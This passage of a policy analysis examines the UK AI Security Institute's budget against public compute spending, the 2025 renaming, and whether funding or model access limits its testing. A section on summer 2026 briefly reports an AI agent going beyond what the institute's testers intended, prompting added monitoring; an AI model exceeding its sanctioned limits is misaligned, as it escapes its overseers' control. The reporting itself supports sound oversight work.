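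Access could also become less useful as other users receive more time. In June 2026 ministers doubled the AIRR capacity available to companies that the Sovereign AI Fund supports. The institute's guarantee protects it from such changes only if officials have fixed the size of its share. The most useful figures to request from the government are the chip-hours that the institute and all users combined used each year. Until the government publishes them, the main ratio should exclude the access, with a note that including it would lower the result.

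### The website's "over £1.5 billion of compute"

The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". The sum matches the Conservative government's total from November 2023, and Labour shelved £1.3 billion of those plans nine months later. The machines that have opened since 2023, including Zenith, cost about £286 million, or 19% of the advertised sum.

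The £1.5 billion figure is far too high as a description of what the institute's researchers can use today. It could be defended as a description of current plans, since AIRR and the new Edinburgh machine together should cost about £1.75 billion, but most of that capacity does not exist yet.

The £1.5 billion figure distorts the ratio on either side. Dividing it by the £66 million a year on the same web page gives 23, which again compares a total for several years with one year's budget. Adding it to the institute's £240 million gives £1,740 million, which makes the institute appear to have as much money as the whole compute programme. That treats priority access as if the institute owned every machine and nobody else used them. It is best to leave the £1.5 billion out and use the institute's actual share of computing time when that figure becomes available.

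### Security money outside the institute

The October 2026 package included £335 million for three other areas of security: £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit. Adding this to the institute's £360 million gives £695 million and lowers the ratio from 4.9 to 2.5. The lower ratio compares compute with AI-related security in general rather than with the institute alone, and some of these programmes have little in common with the institute's work.

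The National Agentic Security Unit's work is the closest to the institute's, and including only this unit gives a ratio of 4.4. Koopman does not say which department will run the unit. If ministers put it inside the institute, its £40 million will belong in the main calculation.

The case for including the cyber money is weaker. The £130 million consists of £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. Both will use AI to defend against attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. The Shield's budget includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies, which is as much growth spending as security. As Stan pointed out, HM Treasury did not explain how far the tools will act without human oversight, so the programme could create the kind of risk the institute studies. Adding the cyber money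 to the institute and the new unit brings the ratio down to 3.3.

Biosecurity spending is even further from the institute's work. Of the £165 million, HM Treasury allocated £100 million to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million will pay for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, which would be useful even if AI did not exist. The best reason to count the laboratory is that it may help protect people from pathogens designed with AI. But it will not test whether an AI model can help someone design a pathogen, which is one of the institute's jobs.

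Koopman also reports £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local councils. Including that as well lowers the ratio to 2.4. Adding the companies' £200 million in AI model credits, which are not public money, would bring it below 2. More than a fifth of the security total would then come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another weakness of the broader security ratio is that there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The government already paid for cyber defence and disease monitoring in 2025, and some of that work dealt with AI, but the June 2025 ratio of 7.3 leaves all of it out. Comparing 7.3 with 2.5 would therefore exaggerate how much the gap narrowed. The fair comparison over time is between 7.3 and 4.9, with the other £335 million reported separately.

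## How to tell what the 2024 election and the 2025 change of name altered

The 2024 election changed the government's compute plans within a month, but no published evidence shows that the election or the change of name raised or lowered the institute's budget. DSIT has not published what the institute received before April 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed it in February 2025, did not mention money when he explained the decision to Parliament. The government announced new sums for the institute in June 2025 and October 2026, but ministers gave clear reasons only for the second.

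An event that comes shortly before a funding decision did not necessarily cause it. To judge whether it did, a reader needs to know what the government had already planned, and preferably a minister's stated reason for changing the plan. For example, DSIT recorded no research spending by the institute in 2024-25 but budgeted £66 million for it in 2025-26. Most likely only DSIT's bookkeeping had changed, even though Kyle renamed the institute less than seven weeks before 2025-26 began.

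### What the parties promised in 2024

In their election manifesto, the Conservatives promised to keep investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, partly to support research into the safe use of AI. They did not propose binding rules for AI developers. Labour promised to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, reduce planning barriers for data centres and create a national data library. It did not promise a supercomputer. The Liberal Democrats wanted a single regulatory framework for AI across the economy. None of the three parties promised the institute a specific budget.

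These commitments make it fairly safe to attribute the compute cancellation of August 2024 to the election. The Conservatives had promised to continue the programme. Labour, which had made no such promise, stopped most of it four weeks after taking office. A re-elected Conservative government might still have delayed or trimmed its plans, because it too would have needed to find the money in a Spending Review.

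The election's effect on the institute is much harder to judge. Labour kept it, and Kyle praised Rishi Sunak for founding it. Giving evidence in December 2024, Kyle told MPs that research funding had risen by 8.5% and that his department had not yet allocated the increase (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He had also stopped some programmes he inherited and warned that others would become lower priorities as new ones took precedence, but he did not name the institute among them. DSIT may have settled the institute's £66 million for 2025-26 in the months after this hearing, so the decision could have come before or after the change of name.

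The best evidence of what the Conservatives would have spent is DSIT's promise in November 2023 to repeat the 2024-25 amount every year until 2030. Labour replaced that promise with a published sum of £60 million a year from April 2026. Both commitments are for a flat cash amount until about the end of the decade, which suggests continuity, as does DSIT's stated aim of maintaining current operations.

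Whether Labour cut the promised amount depends on whether the institute's funding in 2024-25 was above £60 million. Funding for 2025-26, the first year the promise covered, was £66 million. If Labour kept the promise that year, the 2024-25 figure was also £66 million, and the later allocation falls £6 million a year short. But this assumes Labour felt bound by the promise, and there is no evidence that it did.

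### The promise of a statutory footing

Kyle told the same committee hearing that the government would legislate to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties, without making them stricter. The legislation would also make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. He wanted to keep the institute out of "the rough and tumble of politics".

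The following month a Treasury minister, Spencer Livermore (2024), repeated the second promise in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. He wrote that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute, including by making it a statutory body. (The letter is dated 27 January 2024, but it must be from 2025 because Livermore refers to the Action Plan as already published.) "Growing" is the closest any minister came in these months to a commitment on the institute's size, and Livermore named no sum.

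Neither change had happened by December 2026. When Kyle explained the new name in February 2025, less than three months after the hearing, he did not mention the arm's-length body. That month the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the Trump administration. Civil Service World still described the institute as a DSIT directorate in June 2025. In July 2026 Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office, which put it closer to the Prime Minister, although Kyle had intended to move it further from ministers.

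The institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill and argue that its early access to new models has been under threat.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including systems that escape human control. Such measures could be useful, but they would not by themselves make the institute independent or guarantee it access to models.

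Four days before the speech, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November, Burnham said that countries should unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham proposed four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to new laws. The promise of a statutory footing has therefore not been kept, although ministers do not appear to have formally withdrawn it.

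Legal independence would not have protected the institute's budget, because ministers also set the budgets of arm's-length bodies. But it would probably have made the budget easier to trace, since such bodies normally publish their own annual accounts. A legal duty to test new models would have strengthened the institute's case for funding, because cutting its staff below the number needed for the tests would have put it in breach of that duty.

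### What changed with the name

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a month after the government published the Action Plan. He explained the change more fully to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee (Kyle, 2025).

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

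It is less clear how much of the work with security agencies was new. In the statement, Kyle wrote that the institute "will partner" with bodies including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the letter, he wrote that it would "continue to work closely" with partners across government and described the collaboration with the defence laboratory as already under way. The announcement probably gave more prominence to relationships that already existed.

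Bias and freedom of speech were outside the renamed institute's remit. Kyle assured MPs that other DSIT programmes dealt with them, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI. He kept the study of chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control in the institute's remit. Both documents include a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

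Kyle mentioned no budget for the institute in either document, and no separate money for the criminal misuse team. If the team had to share the existing budget, other work would have had to shrink, though probably only slightly. A team of five at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £750,000 a year, or about 1% of £66 million.

### The dispute over the new name

Critics objected to the narrower remit and the reasons for it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. Others argued that ministers were putting economic growth ahead of safety.

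The government's own announcement gives some support to that argument. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a copy of the press release on a defence trade association's website, presents the institute as a way to increase public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". Ministers announced at the same time an agreement with Anthropic, an AI developer whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services.

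Kyle replied in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle argued that Britain had to reduce AI's risks before it could benefit from the technology.

The institute's record before the name change mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth, but not on bias. In the founding paper of November 2023, DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for the institute's tests. In February 2024 the institute published an experiment in which a language model gave a teenager different career advice depending on the parents' wealth. Kyle therefore left out part of the institute's early work when he described the remaining priorities as those the team had "always focussed on". That part was small, however, and when the institute published results for five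 large models in May 2024, it concentrated on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get round safeguards.

Those subjects remained central afterwards. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves without human help. Its researchers also contributed to a large study that year of how chatbots change people's political opinions, so the institute still studied some of AI's effects on society.

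Research published in the first few months after the name change is weak evidence of what changed, because the institute must have started some of it under the old name. Grant calls better show what it wanted to fund next. The institute launched the Systemic Safety Grants, on AI's wider effects on society, before the change, and the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project after it. Alignment is a classic safety problem, and an institute that had given up safety for conventional security would probably not have launched a large new scheme on it.

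The critics were therefore right that the remit became narrower. Their broader claim, that safety became secondary to growth, is harder to prove. The later cut from £66 million to £60 million and the wider gap ratio of June 2025 fit that claim. But when HM Treasury increased the institute's funding in October 2026, it used almost the same argument, that the economic benefits of AI depend on protection against its threats. Ministers justified the institute's work partly by its value to growth both before its budget fell and before it rose, so we cannot tell from that reasoning alone how much money they thought safety deserved.

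### Why the institute received less in June 2025

Pressure on departmental budgets may explain why DSIT had to choose between programmes in the June 2025 settlement, but not why it reduced the institute's funding while increasing that of others. DSIT's overall research budget rose in real terms and ARIA's more than doubled in cash terms, while the institute's annual funding fell by 9%. Kyle told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2024 that DSIT would have to "prioritise really ruthlessly" among research programmes. The settlement is consistent with that approach, but DSIT has not explained how it ranked the institute.

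Advances in AI do not explain the reduction either. In his February letter, Kyle described a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, which was a reason to give the institute more money. The reduction came before the incidents of 2026 and after Kyle and Reeves had both been in office for almost a year.

Two plausible explanations remain. The institute may have had a lower priority than DSIT's other research bodies, or its 2025-26 budget may have included one-off costs. A breakdown of the £66 million would help to distinguish between them. Neither explanation depends on the change of name, and nothing in Kyle's two documents connects the renaming with the settlement.

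### Why the institute received more in October 2026

The October 2026 increase came when the public finances were under more strain. In his *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) blamed the war in the Middle East for higher inflation and borrowing costs. HM Treasury put the extra debt interest at an average of £14 billion a year. General budget pressure cannot explain an increase, though the institute's £120 million, less than 1% of one year's extra interest, was small enough for the Chancellor to find if he wanted to.

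Advances in AI capabilities are the explanation with the best documentary support. HM Treasury justified its security package by citing cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, and said more specifically that the institute's money was to keep the UK at the forefront of understanding what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The Cabinet Office had also recently reported, on 12 October, that two pilot projects with advanced AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computers. Software that can find weaknesses for defenders can also help attackers, so ministers had good reason to want more testing.

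The institute was also taking on more work. The Cabinet Office announced that the institute was already testing the latest generation of models and would help plan the response to incidents involving AI agents. In his speech that day, Narayan gave it a significant role in technical standards and linked this to Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Twelve days later, technical standards were one of the stated purposes of the £120 million. This is more specific evidence than the general references to cyber threats because it connects the money to work ministers had just assigned to the institute.

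The security incidents of 2026 probably contributed, but the link is less direct. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the £120 million to recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, but HM Treasury did not name those incidents among its reasons. Ministers were still clearly thinking about such events. Two weeks before the Budget, the Cabinet Office announced work on how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and Narayan urged companies to investigate unexpected behaviour in their models.

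Ministers were also thinking about warnings of future harm. At the end of September, Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reported that Narayan had called for stronger defences after warnings of an extinction-level event. In his October speech, Narayan referred to extraordinary predictions from AI companies and their employees, and said the government took them seriously. Those predictions and the incidents would both have strengthened the case for the institute, but the published documents do not show how much each contributed.

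Khan reported on 1 December, a month after the Budget, that Burnham had confirmed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers probably used AI tools. The attack could have influenced the £120 million only if ministers already knew about it in October. There is no published evidence that they did, so it should not be part of the explanation.

New ministers may have made the increase more likely. Reeves had settled on £60 million a year for the institute, and Healey added to it three months after he replaced her. Burnham had also given the AI minister a seat in cabinet. In September the Cabinet Office appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which was in charge of the government's AI strategy.

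However, Narayan was already AI minister under Starmer, and Burnham was not an obvious champion of the cause. According to Khan, Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. The models also improved and the incidents occurred around the time the government changed hands, so Reeves might have found more money for the institute too.

A freedom of information request could help to settle this by showing when the institute or its department first asked for extra money, and how much, although officials may withhold advice on how ministers make policy. If the institute or department first asked before 20 July 2026, Burnham's ministers approved the increase but did not propose it.

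## How to judge whether the gap is too wide

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap is too wide. The government could spend five or seven times as much on supercomputers as on the institute and still give the institute enough. It could also narrow the gap by cancelling a supercomputer, which would leave the institute no better off. Most people in the British debate don't propose a budget for the institute. MPs tend to ask for legal powers, and trade bodies for more spending on British AI.

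### The ratio as a sign of priorities

The simplest argument for narrowing the gap is that ministers spend most on what they value most, so a large ratio shows that they value safety less than growth. A speaker in a December 2025 parliamentary debate came close to this view when urging the government to "restore safety to the heart of AI policy" through independent oversight, a stronger statutory remit for the institute and an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

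The best defence of the gap is that supercomputers cost far more than researchers. Equal spending would give the institute £1,750 million over four years, or about £437 million a year. At £150,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for about 2,900 people. The institute has just over 100 technical staff and would struggle to find thousands more specialists, whatever it paid. Even a government that put safety first would probably spend more on supercomputers than on the institute.

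Changes in the institute's own budget are better evidence of priorities. In November 2023 Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told a House of Lords committee that he thought the institute would get about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). DSIT had promised annual funding that month without stating the amount, and his estimate is the best available guide to it. He was speaking from memory and offered to send a breakdown later, so the figure is approximate.

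By that standard, Labour kept the promise in 2025-26 by providing £66 million, then planned to provide about £5 million a year less than promised. Over the five years to March 2030, Camrose's figure comes to £325 million and Labour's 2025 plans to £306 million. The additional £120 million raises Labour's total to between £378 million and £426 million, depending on when the institute receives it. The 2025 plans therefore gave the institute slightly lower priority than the Conservatives had, but the October 2026 Budget more than made up the shortfall in cash terms.

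### Keeping pace with AI capabilities

A stronger argument for more money is that AI models are improving quickly and better models are harder to test and control, so the institute's budget should grow too. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to MPs, accepted most of this and promised that as Britain invested in using powerful AI, the government would "invest in parallel" in understanding and controlling it. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that how fast the technology was moving compared with governments kept her up at night.

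There is good evidence that models are improving quickly. Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is about a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

Testing also appears to be getting harder. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model may fail a hacking task with a small computing budget and succeed with a larger one, so a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look safe. In November the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could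 outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

However, the budget doesn't have to grow as fast as the models improve. A doubling every five months is a more than 700-fold increase over four years, and no government could raise a budget at that rate. Testers can reuse software and automate some of the work, so costs should grow more slowly than capabilities. The argument is convincing against a flat £60 million a year, but it doesn't show whether the right figure is £90 million or £200 million.

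The size of the danger also doesn't show how much the institute should receive. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If he is even roughly right, reducing the risk slightly would be worth far more than £120 million, but a case for giving the institute that money also needs evidence that its tests change what companies or governments do.

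The argument from capabilities is also a weak reason to compare the institute with British supercomputers, because public compute creates little of the risk that the institute studies. Private companies build the most advanced models, mostly abroad and on their own machines. If the government closed AIRR, the institute would still have almost the same models to test. Labour's decision to shelve £1.3 billion of compute in 2024 narrowed the gap without making those models less dangerous.

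There are exceptions. The Sovereign AI Unit gives companies time on AIRR, and a specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, could be risky without being large. The government's efforts to spread AI through public services probably matter more, because a fault in an AI agent does more harm if hospitals and councils depend on it. Spending on adoption is therefore a better reason to expand safety work than spending on supercomputers is.

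Narayan did not promise all the parallel investment to the institute. His examples included £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Some of that money may have reappeared in the October Budget, which funded programmes with the same purposes.

### Security as a condition for growth

Ministers from both parties have argued that safety and growth support each other. Camrose called safety "a necessary precondition to innovation" in 2023. HM Treasury expected its October 2026 package to give investors confidence and encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI.

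According to this argument, organisations are reluctant to use AI they don't trust, and the institute's work makes AI more trustworthy, so funding the institute helps the economy. The first claim is plausible. The second is harder to defend because the institute mostly tests for severe dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control. A council that wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit needs to know whether the answers are correct, and the institute's tests were not designed to check that. There seems to be no published estimate of how much the institute has increased the use of AI.

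Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more direct link, with the institute helping British firms that check AI systems for customers. That industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute could set requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could certify firms that meet them. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate first.

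Even if ministers are right that growth depends on security, their argument does not rule out a very wide funding gap. A building needs a fire inspection before it can open, but the inspection costs much less than the building. The argument also doesn't settle what to do when safety and growth conflict, such as when a worrying test result is a reason to delay a useful product.

### The case for spending more on British AI

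Parts of the industry think the government spends too little on the growth side. Before the Budget, UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, asked Healey for substantial funding for a national strategy. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, said Britain could become a "vassal state" that relied on other countries for its AI infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). A week earlier, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reported a similar warning to Narayan.

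*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) covers an open letter from technology executives in September. The £20 billion they called for is more than 11 times the planned spending on AIRR and the Edinburgh supercomputer.

UKAI bases its case on Britain's dependence on foreign companies for AI models, computing and online services. A recent Google Cloud outage, which UKAI said affected banks, businesses and courts, shows that this dependence can cause harm. But public money may not be able to end it. Camrose told the Lords committee that a semiconductor factory alone would cost "multiple tens of billions of pounds" and might well fail. UKAI's members would also receive much of the extra spending, so their estimate of what the country needs deserves caution.

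Not everyone in the industry thinks the total is the main problem. Flagg welcomed the Action Plan, the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI hardware plan but complained that "nothing joins them together". Woollacott (2026) reports in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that Charlotte Wilson of the cyber security company Check Point called piecemeal announcements "tactical at best" and wanted a strategy written into the defence budget.

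None of this justifies cutting the institute, and the government could accept both the industry's argument and the case for more safety work. If it spent £20 billion on British AI by March 2030 and £360 million on the institute, the gap ratio would rise above 55, but the institute could do as much as before.

Ministers sometimes treat the two aims as one. In June 2026 a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI and national security by citing £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, as well as the institute's access to new models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. British chips could protect the country if a foreign supplier cut it off, but owning them doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Counting the £1.6 billion as security spending would hide the gap without funding more tests.

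The institute may itself make Britain less dependent. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends building the national strengths and alliances that give a medium-sized country influence, and the institute already provides some of that influence. After the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

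### Whether the institute can do its job

A better test than the ratio is whether the institute has enough money for the work ministers have given it. IFP, an American think tank, applied this test to the institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness tasks in the US government's AI plan, and compared that with the center's $15 million budget. The comparison leaves out US spending on supercomputers, because that spending doesn't affect what the tasks cost.

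At $1.33 to the pound, $84 million is about £63 million, close to the institute's original allocation of £60 million. The two bodies have different tasks, so this similarity doesn't show that the British budget is right. A British estimate would need its own list of tasks, with the staff and computing each requires.

The cost of testing could rise quickly. If the institute tested 15 models a year and spent £500,000 on computing for each, it would spend £7.5 million. If reliable results then required four times as much computing, the bill would rise to £30 million. The extra £22.5 million would use up most of a £30 million annual funding increase, leaving £7.5 million for staff and other costs. The actual cost could be much lower if companies let the institute use their models free of charge.

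The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish a shortage of money from a lack of legal powers or access to models.

| Indicator | Published evidence | Sign that money is the constraint | Sign that powers or access are the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Just over 30 in May 2024; more than 100 now | Managers freeze posts they need | Staff are available but have no model to test |
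| Pay and vacancies | Pay is below the private sector; no vacancy figures | Candidates turn down offers that the budget can't raise | Posts are filled, but tests still don't happen |
| Models tested | 16 in the first year; more than 30 by July 2026 | The institute turns down models that companies offer | Companies refuse the institute's requests |
| Time for each test | No regular figures | Testers stop early to save staff time | Companies provide models just before release |
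| Computing used | No figures | Testers choose cheaper, less informative tests | Computing time goes unused |
| Work declined | No figures | Managers reject useful projects on cost | Projects stop because a company won't cooperate |
| Underspend | No figures | The institute spends everything and asks for more | Money is left over at the end of the year |

Judging by its staffing figures, the institute seems to have had enough money to grow quickly in its first years, but pay could still be a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but warn against overstretching them. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff by £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes. The October money could easily cover that, so if pay stays low after April 2027, civil service pay rules are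 a more likely cause than the budget.

The number of models tested is harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 in its first year, and DSIT's total of more than 30 by July 2026 suggests that the Institute did not test many more each year as it grew. It may have tested each model more thoroughly, which would be a good use of a bigger team, or companies may have offered too few models. A list of the models, with the days and staff hours spent on each, would help show which explanation is right.

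An underspend would suggest that the institute had enough cash, but it could also result from slow recruitment or a late grant payment. In March 2026 Narayan put the Alignment Project's grant total at up to £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of that comes from outside backers, so it doesn't show how much spare money the institute had. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder, but grants can pay for the work of specialists who don't want to join the civil service.

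Two episodes from the summer of 2026 suggest that the institute was under strain, though not necessarily for lack of money. In the first, an AI agent went beyond what the institute's testers intended. The institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated, and began to add real-time monitoring and stronger barriers around its tests. Those improvements cost money, but Narayan thought existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents, including those at AI companies. In the second, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director that the institute had taken nearly two months to respond to a request for a meeting. The delay could mean it had too few policy staff, but the request came in July, when Burnham was moving the institute to the Cabinet Office.

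### Evidence about access and legal powers

There is much more direct evidence that a lack of access to models has limited the institute's work. In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not test some developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs wanted the next government to name any companies that had refused. They also asked the government to keep helping the institute recruit, so they did not treat access as the only problem.

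Access then improved, and by June 2026 the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had tested both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. But in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access after 17 days. AJ Bell cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, which may refer to the same episode. A larger budget would not have restored access sooner.

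Ministers have resisted turning the institute into a regulator. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told MPs in July 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave peers much the same answer that October. Narayan repeated it in April 2026 and said the institute's role was to build evidence about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament. On this view, a hospital regulator is better placed than the institute to judge an AI tool for doctors.

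That is a reasonable way to regulate a doctor's tool, but it works less well for a model that could help with a cyber attack before any regulated organisation has used it. A legal power to test such models would help, although an American company might obey the White House and delay its British release instead. The delay would spare Britain some of the immediate risk, but people using the model abroad could still attack British hospitals and companies.

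The government has not settled the question. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said in October 2026 that senior officials had admitted they did not yet know how or when ministers would act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's AI security inquiry will issue separate calls for evidence on particular topics, so MPs could ask the institute for the figures missing from the table.

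### Whether more money would have stopped Grok

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to testing, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

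Testing could have prevented the harm only if xAI had given the institute the right version of Grok before release, the institute had tested whether users could make such images, and xAI had then fixed the problem or delayed the release. More money could have paid for the test, but it could not have made xAI hand over the model or act on the result. The institute also concentrates on other dangers, although its criminal misuse team works on child sexual abuse.

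Testing was hardly needed to find the problem once the images began to appear in large numbers. By then the useful tools were a clear law and a regulator able to enforce it quickly. The speaker in the December 2025 debate had already complained that the Online Safety Act of 2023 left out deepfake pornography and that Parliament was only then fixing this. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers power to apply rules on illegal content to previously unregulated chatbots. More money for the institute would therefore probably have made little difference to Grok, while earlier legislation and faster enforcement might have prevented many of the images.
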